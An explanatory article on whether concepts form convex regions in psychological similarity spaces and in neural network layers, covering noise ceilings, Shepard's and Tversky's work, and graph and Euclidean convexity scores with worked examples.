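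The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data as well as the method. When Hebart and colleagues applied SPoSE to the full 4.70 million responses, they got 66 dimensions, partly because some mixed dimensions split, including one that had combined "green" with "plant-related". The method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) needed only 35 dimensions for the same collection. None of these figures establishes the number of dimensions in the human mind.

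### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% is close to the best possible, because people often disagree about which object is the odd one out. The best score any model could reach given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and kept the 614 triplets with at least 20 usable responses. On average, 67.3% of people gave the most common answer, so a model that gives one answer per triplet could be right at most 67.3% of the time.

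The ceiling is this low because random triplets often contain three unrelated objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car. If 90% of people agreed on half of the triplets and 45% on the other half, the ceiling would be 67.5%.

The first method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because each person's answer helps determine the majority it is compared with. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, avoided this by using 1,000 triplets that 30 people had judged. They predicted each person's answer from the majority of the others, and these predictions were correct 67.8% of the time. Since guessing would score 33.3%, SPoSE's 63.7% covers about nine tenths of the distance from guessing to either ceiling.

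People who see the same triplet twice agree with themselves much more than they agree with others. Hebart and colleagues found a ceiling of about 86% within individuals, although this may be too high, because the triplet was repeated after only 16 to 20 others and people may have remembered their answers. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people rather than carelessness. A space fitted to everyone's responses describes the population and may fit some members badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues note, for example, that a chef may classify foods differently from other people.

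### Shepard's law

A bird that finds one berry edible has to decide whether to eat a slightly different one. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for such cases: the tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a space that comes from multidimensional scaling. In symbols, it is close to

g(d) = exp(−kd)

where d is the distance and k sets how fast the tendency falls. Roads and Love built this assumption into their space, and the chairs and footstool of the exemplar model above followed it too, with similarity halving at every unit of distance.

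In Shepard's explanation, the learner assumes that the first berry belongs to a region of things with the same consequence, but does not know the region's location, size or shape (summarised in Shepard and Kannappan, 1990, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*). The chance that a second berry is edible is the chance that this region also contains it.

On a line, the region might be an interval of length 1, 2 or 4, with equal probability, and equally likely to be in any position that includes the first berry. An interval of length s also covers a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Averaging over the three lengths gives a probability of 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance 3. Each step leaves between 40% and 50% of the previous value, which is close to exponential decay. The decay is exactly exponential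 if the lengths have the probability density k² s exp(−ks):

∫ (1 − d/s) k² s exp(−ks) ds = exp(−kd)

with the integral running from s = d to infinity.

On this account, two things seem similar because they are likely to fall under the same concept, and people do not build concepts out of similarities. As the learner finds out which other berries are edible, the curve should move closer to the real pattern of edible and inedible berries. But the calculation above is not evidence that concepts are convex, because it assumes that the region is an interval.

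### Tversky's objections

The distance between two points is the same in both directions, and a direct route is never longer than a detour. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgments break both rules. When he asked 69 people to choose between "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea", 66 chose the first.

Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead of points. In his contrast model, similarity increases with the features that two things share and decreases with those that only one of them has. The features of the thing being compared, here the subject of the sentence, count for more than those of the thing it is compared with. Imagine that the two countries share 5 features, that North Korea has 3 others and that China, about which people know more, has 8 others. If the subject's own features have a weight of 0.8 and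 the other country's a weight of 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is

5 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 1

and that of China to North Korea is

5 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = −2

His example against the triangle inequality, the rule about detours, also involves countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not at all similar. Similarity also changes with context. Kriegeskorte and Mur mention that a cat and a dog may seem more alike when people compare them alongside a bird.

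Dissimilarity ratings that violate the triangle inequality, which says that a direct distance can't be longer than a detour through a third point, don't necessarily rule out a geometric space. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 3, of Cuba and Russia as 4, and of Jamaica and Russia as 9. These ratings can't be distances in any space, because 9 is more than 3 + 4. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add 2 to every rating, which gives 5, 6 and 11, and these fit exactly on a line. According to Victor and colleagues, whenever symmetric distances fit a set of judgments about which item is closer, distances that also obey the triangle inequality fit them too.

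Asymmetry is harder to explain away, and it can appear even when people judge only which of two items is closer to a third. A person might say that B is closer to A than C is, that A is closer to C than B is, and that C is closer to B than A is. If distances were symmetric, AB would be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB, which is impossible. Victor and colleagues use such cycles to measure how far a set of judgments departs from symmetry.

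Researchers also test whether judgments fit a tree, in which the distance between two items depends on where their branches meet. A dog and a wolf would then be equally far from a canoe. Trees satisfy the triangle inequality, but they differ from the space Gärdenfors describes because most have no straight line of intermediate points between two items.

### Changing the weights with the context

Defenders of geometric models reply that people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. In Nosofsky's 1986 model, each dimension's weight depends on the context, so an apple and a tomato can be more alike when people compare them as balls than when they compare them as food.

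Suppose that distance is again the weighted sum of the differences. The first dimension is location and the second is politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 10) and Russia at (10, 10). People comparing Jamaica with Cuba may think mainly of location, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is 1. When they compare Cuba with Russia, they may think mainly of politics, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the distance is also 1. Jamaica and Russia differ by 10 on both dimensions, so they are 10 apart for any weights that add up to 1. The triangle inequality holds for each set of weights, but it appears to fail when we combine distances from different sets, because 10 is more than 1 + 1. Kriegeskorte and Mur add that the order in which people see two items may affect the weights, which could produce asymmetry.

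This reply risks explaining too much. If the weights can take any values in any comparison, almost no judgment could count against the model. A real test needs a rule that sets the weights before the judgment is known. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, provide one for images. They take the representations x and y of two images in a neural network and compute their similarity as

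s(x, y) = xᵀ A y

where A is a table of weights that depends on a third image, the context. If A has only the weights a₁ and a₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula becomes a₁x₁y₁ + a₂x₂y₂.

One of their triplets contains a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. In a simplified version, the first dimension stands for animals and the second for vehicles. The dog is at (1, 0), the canoe is at (0, 1), and the cart, which is a bit of both, is at (0.6, 0.8). With no context, both weights are 1. Showing a picture of a deer as context might raise the weight for animals to 2 and lower that for vehicles to 0.5.

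| Pair | Similarity without context | Similarity with the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Canoe and cart | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | Dog | Canoe |

The model of Born and colleagues made the same switch, and the canoe was also the human choice in the context of the deer.

They converted the judgments of Roads and Love into triplets, each with two photographs a person had chosen and one the person had not, and used the query as the context. They trained the rule for A on about a million triplets and tested it on 125,710 others, using representations from three image networks. Each network had an original version and one that earlier researchers had adjusted to match human judgments. The context-sensitive model was right 8 to 9 percentage points more often than a similar model that ignored the context, a relative gain of about 15% for the adjusted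 networks and 11 to 17% for the original ones.

The gain shows that the query helps predict the answer, but it does not show that the model shifts its attention as people do. Nobody chose an odd one out in these trials. Born and colleagues instead assumed that two photographs similar to the query are also similar to each other, which may be false. For example, a beer bottle is like a fizzy drink because both are beverages, and like a packet of cigarettes because both are age-restricted, but the drink and the cigarettes have little in common.

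In every triplet, the conversion also makes the correct answer the photograph that the person did not choose as similar to the query. A model could therefore do well by finding the image least like the context. The formula allows this because, if c represents the context and A = ccᵀ, the similarity of x and y becomes (x·c)(y·c), which is high when both images resemble the context. Some of the improvement may come from this shortcut. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may have introduced regularities of its own. They also note that A can reweight any direction in the space, whereas people seem able to shift attention only between certain fixed dimensions. Because their A is symmetric, the model gives the same similarity from x to y as from y to x, so it cannot account for Tversky's asymmetries.

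Concepts could still be convex if the weights changed with context. Within one context, applying A stretches, rotates or flattens the space, which keeps convex regions convex. But the boundaries between concepts can move from one context to another. If the dog and the canoe are the prototypes of "animal" and "vehicle", the cart counts as a vehicle without context but as an animal beside the deer. So each concept may be convex in every context without occupying the same region in all of them.

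## How is the convexity of a concept measured inside a neural network?

Researchers can read the coordinates of points in a neural network directly, so they do not have to reconstruct the space from similarity judgments. But a layer may have 768 dimensions, and they have only a sample of its points. Tětková and colleagues therefore estimate convexity from pairs of points in the same class, using two scores. One is based on straight lines through the representation space, and the other on paths from one data point to the next.

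### Straight lines between members of a class

The Euclidean convexity score applies the definition of a convex set to a sample. For a given layer and class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the inputs through the network, and record the layer's vector for each input that the network assigns to the class.
2. Pick two of these vectors at random.
3. Place 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
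4. Feed each of the 10 points into the rest of the network, as if it had come from a real input. The pair's score is the share of points that the network assigns to the class.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and average the scores.

Suppose a tiny network takes a single number, x, and decides whether x is far from zero. Its first layer has two units, which output x and −x but replace negative numbers with zero. An input of 2 becomes (2, 0), and an input of −2 becomes (0, 2). The network classifies x as "far" if the two outputs add up to more than 1.

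In the input space, "far" has two pieces, one below −1 and one above 1. Of ten evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, only the four at about ±1.27 and ±1.64 are far, so this pair scores 0.4. After the first layer, the line between the pair runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The coordinates of every point on it add up to 2, so all ten points are far and the pair scores 1. The first layer has folded the number line at zero, which puts both pieces inside one convex region.

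A region in two pieces, one on each side of zero, can still get a fairly high score. Two inputs on the same side score 1. When the inputs are on opposite sides, the line between them still starts and ends inside the class, so the points near its ends usually count toward the score. If half of the pairs were on the same side and the other half scored 0.4, the class would average 0.7.

The midpoint of the line in the first layer is (1, 1), which no input can produce because one of the two units always outputs zero. The Euclidean score therefore depends partly on how a network classifies vectors that would never occur in use.

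### Paths through the data

The graph convexity score uses only vectors that come from real inputs:

1. Take the layer's vectors for inputs of all classes, and treat each vector as a node in a graph.
2. Join each node to its 10 nearest neighbours. The length of each edge is the Euclidean distance between its two ends.
3. Pick two nodes of the same class and find the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm. It works outwards from one node, and at each step settles the distance of the nearest node it has not yet dealt with.
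4. The pair's score is the share of intermediate nodes on the path that belong to the class. If an edge joins the two nodes directly, the score is 1. If no path exists, it is 0.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and average the scores.

Suppose a simplified graph, with fewer edges than a real one, contains eight dogs, numbered 1 to 8, and one cat. The edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–cat, cat–4, 4–5 and 7–8 have length 1, and the edges 3–6 and 6–4 have length 1.5. Starting from dog 1, Dijkstra's algorithm reaches dog 2 at distance 1, dog 3 at 2, the cat at 3, dog 6 at 3.5, dog 4 at 4 and dog 5 at 5. The shortest path to dog 4 goes through the cat, because the route through dog 6 has length 5.

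| Pair of dogs | Shortest path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Direct edge | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 1–2–3–cat–4–5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 3–cat–4 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | None | 0 |

The average score over all 28 pairs of dogs is 0.47, but it rises to 0.82 without the twelve pairs that have no path between them. A low score can therefore mean that the paths pass through another class, or that the graph is disconnected.

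Tětková and colleagues call a set of nodes convex if it contains at least one shortest path between any two members. The usual definition in network science is stricter. According to *Convex skeletons of complex networks* (2017), a convex set must contain all the shortest paths between any two members, and a set that contains at least one is only "isometric". The difference rarely matters here, since two paths seldom have exactly the same length when edge lengths are measured distances.

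### Why the two scores can disagree

Both scores test whether a class contains the points between its members. A point is between two others if going through it does not lengthen the trip from one to the other. Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien (2018) note in *From Actions to Effects* that this idea applies to graphs as well as to ordinary space. With Euclidean distance, the points between two others are those on the straight line connecting them. In a graph, they are the nodes on a shortest path. A class may contain all the points between its members under one of these distances but not under the other.

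For example, the dogs in a sample might form a curved band, the upper half of a ring with inner radius 4 and outer radius 6. The hollow inside the ring contains no data, but the network would classify any point there as a cat. For two dogs at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), only the first and last of the ten points on the straight line between them fall inside the band, so the Euclidean score is 0.2. The shortest path through the graph must follow the band from dog to dog, so the graph score is 1.

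The graph score is this high only because the hollow is empty. If cats filled it, the shortest path would probably go straight across it, since the straight line is 10 long and the curve through the middle of the band is almost 16.

Two separated clusters can produce the opposite result. Suppose the tiny network receives inputs at steps of 0.4 from −2.4 to 2.4, and each input is joined to its two nearest neighbours in the first layer. The far inputs form two groups, with the near inputs between them. The path from −2 to 2 passes through nine other inputs, and only four of them (−1.6, −1.2, 1.2 and 1.6) are far. The graph score for this pair is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, although its Euclidean score in the same layer is 1.

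Tětková and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the two scores across the classes in their experiments. They note on their poster that graph convexity "resembles connectivity". A high graph score shows that short steps can link members of a class without passing through many members of other classes, but not that the region has the shape Gärdenfors predicted.

### Why the last layer is always convex

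The last step of a typical classifier gives each class k a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's vector z plus a constant:

aₖ(z) = wₖ·z + bₖ

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ(z) = exp(aₖ(z)) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(z))

The denominator is the same for every class, and exp(a) increases with a, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Class k therefore beats class j when

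(wₖ − wⱼ)·z + bₖ − bⱼ > 0

The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space. As with prototypes, the region of class k is the intersection of one half-space for each rival class, so it is convex.

The proof works for any weights, including the random ones that a network has before training. A perfect Euclidean score in the last layer is therefore a consequence of the classifier's formula and not a discovery about the network's concepts. (The regions are also the cells of a power diagram, but the centres of such cells need not be typical examples.)

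The same argument does not apply to earlier layers, because nonlinear steps lie between them and the classifier. In the tiny network, "far" is convex after the first layer but in two pieces before it. The proof also does not cover the graph score, which is often below 1 even in the last layer. For a model of human movement, Tětková and colleagues suggest that each class may consist of several disconnected groups, as in the two-cluster example.

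### Changing the coordinates

An invertible affine map multiplies every vector by a matrix M, in a way that another matrix can undo, and then adds a constant vector c. Stretches, rotations, shears and shifts are all of this kind. Such a map not only keeps lines straight but also preserves the relative positions of the points on them:

M(t x + (1 − t) y) + c = t(M x + c) + (1 − t)(M y + c)

If the next layer's weights undo the map, the network assigns each of the ten points to the same class as before, so the Euclidean score does not change.

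The graph score is guaranteed to stay the same only under isometries, such as rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve all distances, and uniform scaling, which multiplies all distances by the same factor. These changes keep each node's neighbours and the shortest paths the same. An uneven stretch can change both. For example, a dog at (0, 0) is closer to another dog at (0, 1) than to a cat at (2, 0). Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of three moves the second dog to (0, 3), so the cat is now closer.

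Two networks that classify every input identically can therefore have different graph scores. The graph score is robust to such changes of coordinates only in a limited sense, although Tětková and colleagues describe convexity as robust to them.

### Which labels, and how many classes?

The Euclidean test needs a classifier, because nobody has labelled the points between two photographs' vectors. A pretrained network often has no classifier for the classes of interest, so Tětková and colleagues train a linear layer on top of the unchanged network and use its predictions as labels throughout the network. For images, this layer was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the fine-tuned network. Because most of its labels were wrong, the pretrained network's convexity scores describe the added layer's classes better than they describe the human categories.

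The graph score can also be computed with true labels. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* for 27 broad categories of objects from THINGS, with 100 photographs of each. The score then describes how human categories are arranged in the network's space, whereas with predicted labels it describes the classes the network has formed. With true labels, even the last layer may fail the Euclidean definition, because a dog that the network mistakes for a cat lies in the cat region, possibly between two real cats.

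The number of classes affects what counts as a high graph score. If labels are random and there are C classes of equal size, each intermediate node has a 1/C chance of belonging to the right class. When Tětková and colleagues assigned labels at random, the average graph scores for their pretrained networks were close to 1/C.

| Type of data | Classes | 1/C | Score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
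| Images | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Text | 20 | 5% | 5.13% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 9.15% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.5% | 12.74% |
| Human activity | 4 | 25% | 25.05% |

In the supplement to the 2025 version of their paper, they correct for this when they compare different numbers of groups. With b = 1/C, the corrected score is

(score − b) / (1 − b)

A raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.40 with four classes but stays at about 0.55 with a thousand. The random baseline applies only to the graph score. For the Euclidean score, the tiny network example suggests that even badly non-convex classes can score well above 1/C.

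### Sample size, neighbours and hubs

If the sample is too small, a node's nearest neighbours may be far away, and a path can jump over a region that belongs to another class. Connecting each node to too many neighbours also creates long edges that act as shortcuts, while connecting it to too few breaks the graph into pieces.

Tětková and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour graphs with 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours on 5,000 images from 100 classes, and the differences in score were negligible. They also tried joining all points within a fixed distance of each other, which left many points disconnected and pushed the scores towards zero. When they ignored pairs with no path between them, the scores were very close to those from the nearest-neighbour graphs. The choice of graph thus mattered mainly because of how missing paths are scored.

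In *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012) note that a large graph of n points is not connected if the number of neighbours is below about log n. For the 50,000 images in the full experiment, log n is 10.8, so 10 neighbours may be barely enough. However, the rule is approximate, and real representations are not the smooth random samples that the theory assumes.

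Alamgir and von Luxburg also show why the edges need lengths. If every edge counts as one step, shortest paths make large detours around regions where the data are dense, because the edges there are short and crossing the region takes many of them. The shortest path between two dogs might then leave a dense cluster of dogs. Tětková and colleagues avoid this problem by using Euclidean distances as edge lengths.

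In high-dimensional spaces, a few points often become hubs, meaning they are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied this by counting how often each point appears among the neighbours of others. Hubs could distort the graph score if many shortest paths run through them. A hub from the cat class would raise the score of cats and lower the score of any other class, such as dogs, whose paths run through it. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) reports evidence that searches for near neighbours in such graphs pass through hubs heavily in their early stages, though these searches don't necessarily follow shortest paths. Tětková and colleagues found only mild hubness in most of their data and did not correct for it.

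### Comparison with other geometric measures

Many networks, including the tiny network, use units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. In these networks, all inputs that switch on exactly the same units form a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope, and the network applies a single affine map to everything inside it. A concept's region usually consists of many polytopes or parts of them, and their union may not be convex.

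In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) gave each polytope a code, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. To estimate how densely boundaries are packed between two images, they divided the Hamming distance between the images' codes (the number of places in which the codes differ) by the Euclidean distance between the images' vectors. In a trained image network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference was small but grew towards the output, and it was absent in an untrained network.

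The Hamming distance describes how varied the network's representations of a class are, whereas the graph score describes whether other classes lie between its members. In an invented example by Tětková and colleagues, elephants have a Hamming distance of 3 and a graph score of 0.5, while zebras have a Hamming distance of 1.8 and a graph score of 1. The zebras are spread over several polytopes but form one connected group.

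*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the codes along a straight line between two inputs. In the first layer, each unit's boundary is flat and spans the whole input space, so a straight line crosses it at most once, and the Hamming distance from the starting point's code never decreases. In a deeper network this distance can decrease, which is a sign that the network has folded the space.

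We can see this in the tiny network by adding a third unit, in a second layer, that is on when x is far from zero. As x goes from −2 to 2, the code changes from 011 to 010, then to 100 and finally to 101. The distances from the first code are 0, 1, 3 and 2. The distance drops at the end because the third unit is on at 2, as it was at −2.

Other researchers measure how easily flat boundaries can separate classes. They call the cloud of points for one class its manifold. The manifold capacity of a layer is

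α = P / N

where P is the largest number of manifolds that flat boundaries can separate when the layer has N features, as *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) explains. According to *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), capacity is higher when the manifolds are small, have few dimensions and have centres that are only weakly correlated.

*Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) shows that linear separability depends on the convex hulls of the classes. A flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points exactly when their hulls do not overlap. A curved band of dogs is not convex, but a flat boundary can still separate it from cats whose hull does not overlap the band's hull. If some cats lie in the hollow of the band, no flat boundary can separate the cats from the dogs. Jäger's test of colour terms also tested separability, since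 he looked for flat boundaries between the chips of different terms.

Graph convexity correlates with some of these geometric properties more than others. Across 1,000 image classes, Tětková and colleagues found almost no correlation between graph convexity and three estimates of how many dimensions a class's points occupy. They also grouped images with 24 variants of standard clustering methods and computed the corrected graph score of each grouping. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, which is high when points are close to their own group and far from the next one. For these groupings, at least, a high graph score mostly meant compact, well-separated groups.

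## Are concept regions in trained networks convex?

*On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) measured convexity in networks for five kinds of data: images, body movement, speech, text and medical images. Tětková and colleagues revised the study later that year, and *Nature Communications* published it in July 2025. The revised version has more image classes and different text and medical data.

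| Data | Classes in the first version | Classes in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 56 kinds of object | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Movement | 4 levels of activity | 4 levels of activity |
| Speech | 10 spoken digits | 10 spoken digits |
| Text | Positive and negative | 20 topics |
| Medical images | Male and female, from brain scans | 8 types of blood cell |

Each network was first pretrained without these labels. The image network, data2vec, learned to give a partly hidden picture the same representation as the whole picture. The movement network learned to detect whether a wrist-sensor recording had been altered. Each network was then fine-tuned to classify its inputs.

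Concept regions were approximately convex in all five domains before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning generally made them more convex. In the blood-cell network, the graph score rose fastest in the early layers and levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. With random labels, the scores were only 12.7% and 12.1%. The Euclidean score reached 100% in the last layer, as the classifier's formula guarantees.

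Some fine-tuned networks had less than perfect graph scores even in the last layer. In the text network, closely related topics lay so near each other that some shortest paths between texts on one topic passed through texts on another. In the movement network, sedentary behaviour and moderate-to-vigorous activity each formed several clusters.

These scores can't rank the domains. Correcting for the number of classes isn't enough, because the score also depends on how many examples of each class are in the graph. The networks also differ between domains. *SEMASIA* (2026) compares the ten-neighbour graphs that different image models produce from the same pictures. Properties of the graph, such as its diameter, helped predict a model's family, even after the analysis controlled for the model's size and number of dimensions. A difference in graph score between two models may therefore partly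 reflect their design.

### More convex than chance

Random labels are an easy baseline to beat because they break every link between a photograph and its class. Any network that places similar photographs close together will do better. For example, an ImageNet class's 50 photographs might form ten separate groups of five, with only other classes on the paths between groups. Each photograph would share a group with 4 of the other 49, so the class would score about 8%. A class split into ten pieces would therefore score about sixty times the 0.13% that random labels gave for images.

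A score above this baseline also doesn't show that training made the regions convex, because some convexity can come from similarities in the data. The first version of the study included nine colours and 47 textures as well as kinds of object. Pictures of the same colour already formed clusters in the vectors that entered the first layer, whereas textures became more clustered towards the last layer.

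A class is convex only if every pair of its members scores 100%. Before fine-tuning, the blood-cell classes scored far above chance but weren't convex. After fine-tuning, they were close to convex, but only on the graph score, on which a curved band can also score 100%.

*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article for the researchers' university, quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as saying that convexity is "surprisingly common in deep networks" and may emerge naturally as machines learn. The first claim is fair if "convexity" means approximate convexity. Supporting the second requires a comparison between trained and untrained networks, which random labels don't provide.

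### Why training might make regions convex

The simplest explanation is that a classifier ends in a linear step, which gives every class a convex region in the last layer. As fine-tuning reduces the network's errors, more of each class's members fall inside that region and fewer members of other classes do. If the network becomes very accurate, the members of each class nearly meet the requirements for convexity in that layer. The linear step constrains earlier layers less directly, but they still have to prepare the inputs for the last one.

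If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should make a concept more convex only if the concept helps with the task. Speech models are a good test because the same recordings can be sorted by word or by speaker. In *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024) fine-tuned seven models on both tasks separately and computed graph scores with true labels. Training on words made words and phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) more convex and speakers less convex. Training on speakers had the opposite effect.

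The first version of the five-domain study found the same pattern for spoken digits, with phonemes becoming more convex and speakers less convex. The results for images fit this pattern less well, since colours and textures also became more convex after the network learned to classify objects. Perhaps they help to identify objects, but the study didn't test this.

The pretraining task also affects convexity. In three image transformers, Dorszewski and colleagues found that convexity rose through the first half of the layers, then kept rising in the fine-tuned versions but levelled off or fell in the pretrained ones. Among the pretrained speech models, the convexity of word regions rose across the layers in every family except wav2vec2, where it peaked at layer 8 and then fell to the level of the early layers. Wav2vec2 learns to predict units of sound, while the others learn to predict more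 abstract categories, so information about words may be less useful in its last layers.

Tětková and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms. The first is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of an input. For each part, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors v₁, v₂, … from all the parts:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the vectors always lies in their convex hull. For example, weighting the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives (1, 1), which lies inside the triangle with those vectors as corners.

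*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) builds on this fact to propose that concepts in the image model DINOv2 are convex regions. A transformer adds the outputs of several heads, and adding convex sets gives another convex set. If a and a′ belong to one convex set and b and b′ to another, then

t(a + b) + (1 − t)(a′ + b′) = (ta + (1 − t)a′) + (tb + (1 − t)b′)

The right-hand side is again the sum of a point from the first set and a point from the second. But each attention average combines vectors from a single input. The output for one dog photograph therefore stays within the convex hull of that photograph's own vectors, and this alone doesn't make points between the outputs for two dog photographs count as dogs.

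The second mechanism is the individual unit, which is on in one half-space and off in the other, so the condition for separating sets with a flat boundary also applies to it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves this. To detect a concept with one unit, a network must keep the concept's convex hull apart from the convex hull of everything else.

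Many convex concepts don't meet this condition. If cats are at 1 on a line, dogs at 2 and wolves at 3, the dogs occupy a convex region, but no single unit can separate them from both neighbours. Two units can, if a later layer requires both "above 1.5" and "below 2.5". A layer that combines units with "or" instead may produce a region that isn't convex.

### Connected but not convex

Two layers are enough to produce a region in several pieces, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes. Some networks can't do this. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) states a theorem that every class has a connected region in the input space if three conditions hold:

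- No layer has more units than the one before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, which means that it loses no more dimensions than the sizes of the layers require.
- The nonlinear function is continuous, always increases, and can output any number.

We can see why by working backwards from the last layer, where each region is convex and therefore in one piece. Undoing the nonlinear function may bend the region, which can make it non-convex, but can't split it. Undoing the weighted sums replaces each point with the flat set of points that map to it. Nearby points have nearby flat sets, so the region stays in one piece.

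The tiny network in the previous section breaks two of these conditions. It has two units for a single input, and its units output zero for every negative number, which is how "far from zero" could have two pieces. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) constructs a network with two inputs in which one class covers two separate regions, one where the inputs add up to more than 2 and one where they add up to less than −4.

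Other groups have examined the regions of trained classifiers in the space of input images rather than in hidden layers. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) looked for paths between images that an ImageNet classifier assigned to the same class. The algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint back into the class with the smallest possible change, then repeats this on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, and for 2,000 pairs in which one image was an altered picture of something else or altered random noise.

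Concept regions in trained networks seem to be connected, but they aren't convex. If a region were convex, every mixture of images from it would also be in it. A random mixture of two images from the same class stayed in that class only about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually fell outside it.

This also shows why tests on pairs can make a region look more convex than it is. Mixing five images takes four steps, each adding one image. If each step had an independent 80% chance of staying in the class, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the mixtures would stay in it through all four. The Euclidean convexity score tests only pairs, so its average could be high even if many mixtures of more than two images leave the class.

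Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the test from paths to surfaces. They took four images of one class, joined them in a loop of paths within the class, and asked whether a surface could fill the loop without leaving the class. They first tried a sheet of weighted averages of the four images. If any point on the sheet belonged to another class, they divided the sheet into four smaller ones and moved the misclassified corners back into the class.

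All 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers were filled, so there was no sign of holes at the resolution tested. But the original sheet passed in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. Each failure is a counterexample to convexity, because some mixture of four class members lies outside the class.

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained networks with untrained ones on a smaller set of images. On average, 82% of the sampled points on the first sheet belonged to the right class in the trained networks, and 7% in the untrained ones. This supports Hansen's suggestion that training makes regions more convex. However, an untrained network puts almost every input in one class, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust its scores to get several classes, which may account for part of the difference.

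### Does convexity predict later performance?

If convex concepts are easier to learn, classes that are more convex after pretraining should be easier to recognise after fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues tested this by comparing each class's convexity in the pretrained network with its recall (the share of its members classified correctly) in the fine-tuned network.

In the first version of the study, the correlation between graph convexity and recall was 0.52. In the revised version, it was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. The revision used many more image classes, new text and medical data, and the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it isn't clear which change weakened the correlation.

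Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction explains, which is 27% for a correlation of 0.52 but only about 5% for 0.22 and 6% for 0.24. If convexity and recall both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that the more convex of two random classes had the higher recall 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two scores correlate with each other at 0.57, so they aren't independent evidence.

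The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because random errors in recall weaken the correlation. Each class has 50 test images, so a single image changes recall by two percentage points.

Combining different domains can have the opposite effect. Suppose four image classes cover every combination of a convexity score of 0.2 or 0.4 and a recall of 70% or 90%. Four spoken-digit classes cover every combination of a convexity score of 0.7 or 0.9 and a recall of 95% or 100%. Convexity and recall are uncorrelated within each domain, but their correlation across all eight classes is 0.71. This effect could explain part of the 0.52 correlation in the first version. It is less of a concern for the revised version if every class counted equally, because 1,000 of its 1,042 classes were image classes.

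Even within one domain, convexity may not be the cause of higher recall. Zebras look like each other and unlike most other things, so a pretrained network will probably group them compactly and a fine-tuned one will probably recognise them. Mislabelled photographs would lower both a class's recall and its convexity, if convexity is computed with the dataset's labels. To show that convexity itself helps, researchers would need to compare equally distinctive classes, or make some classes more convex during training and test whether their recall improves.

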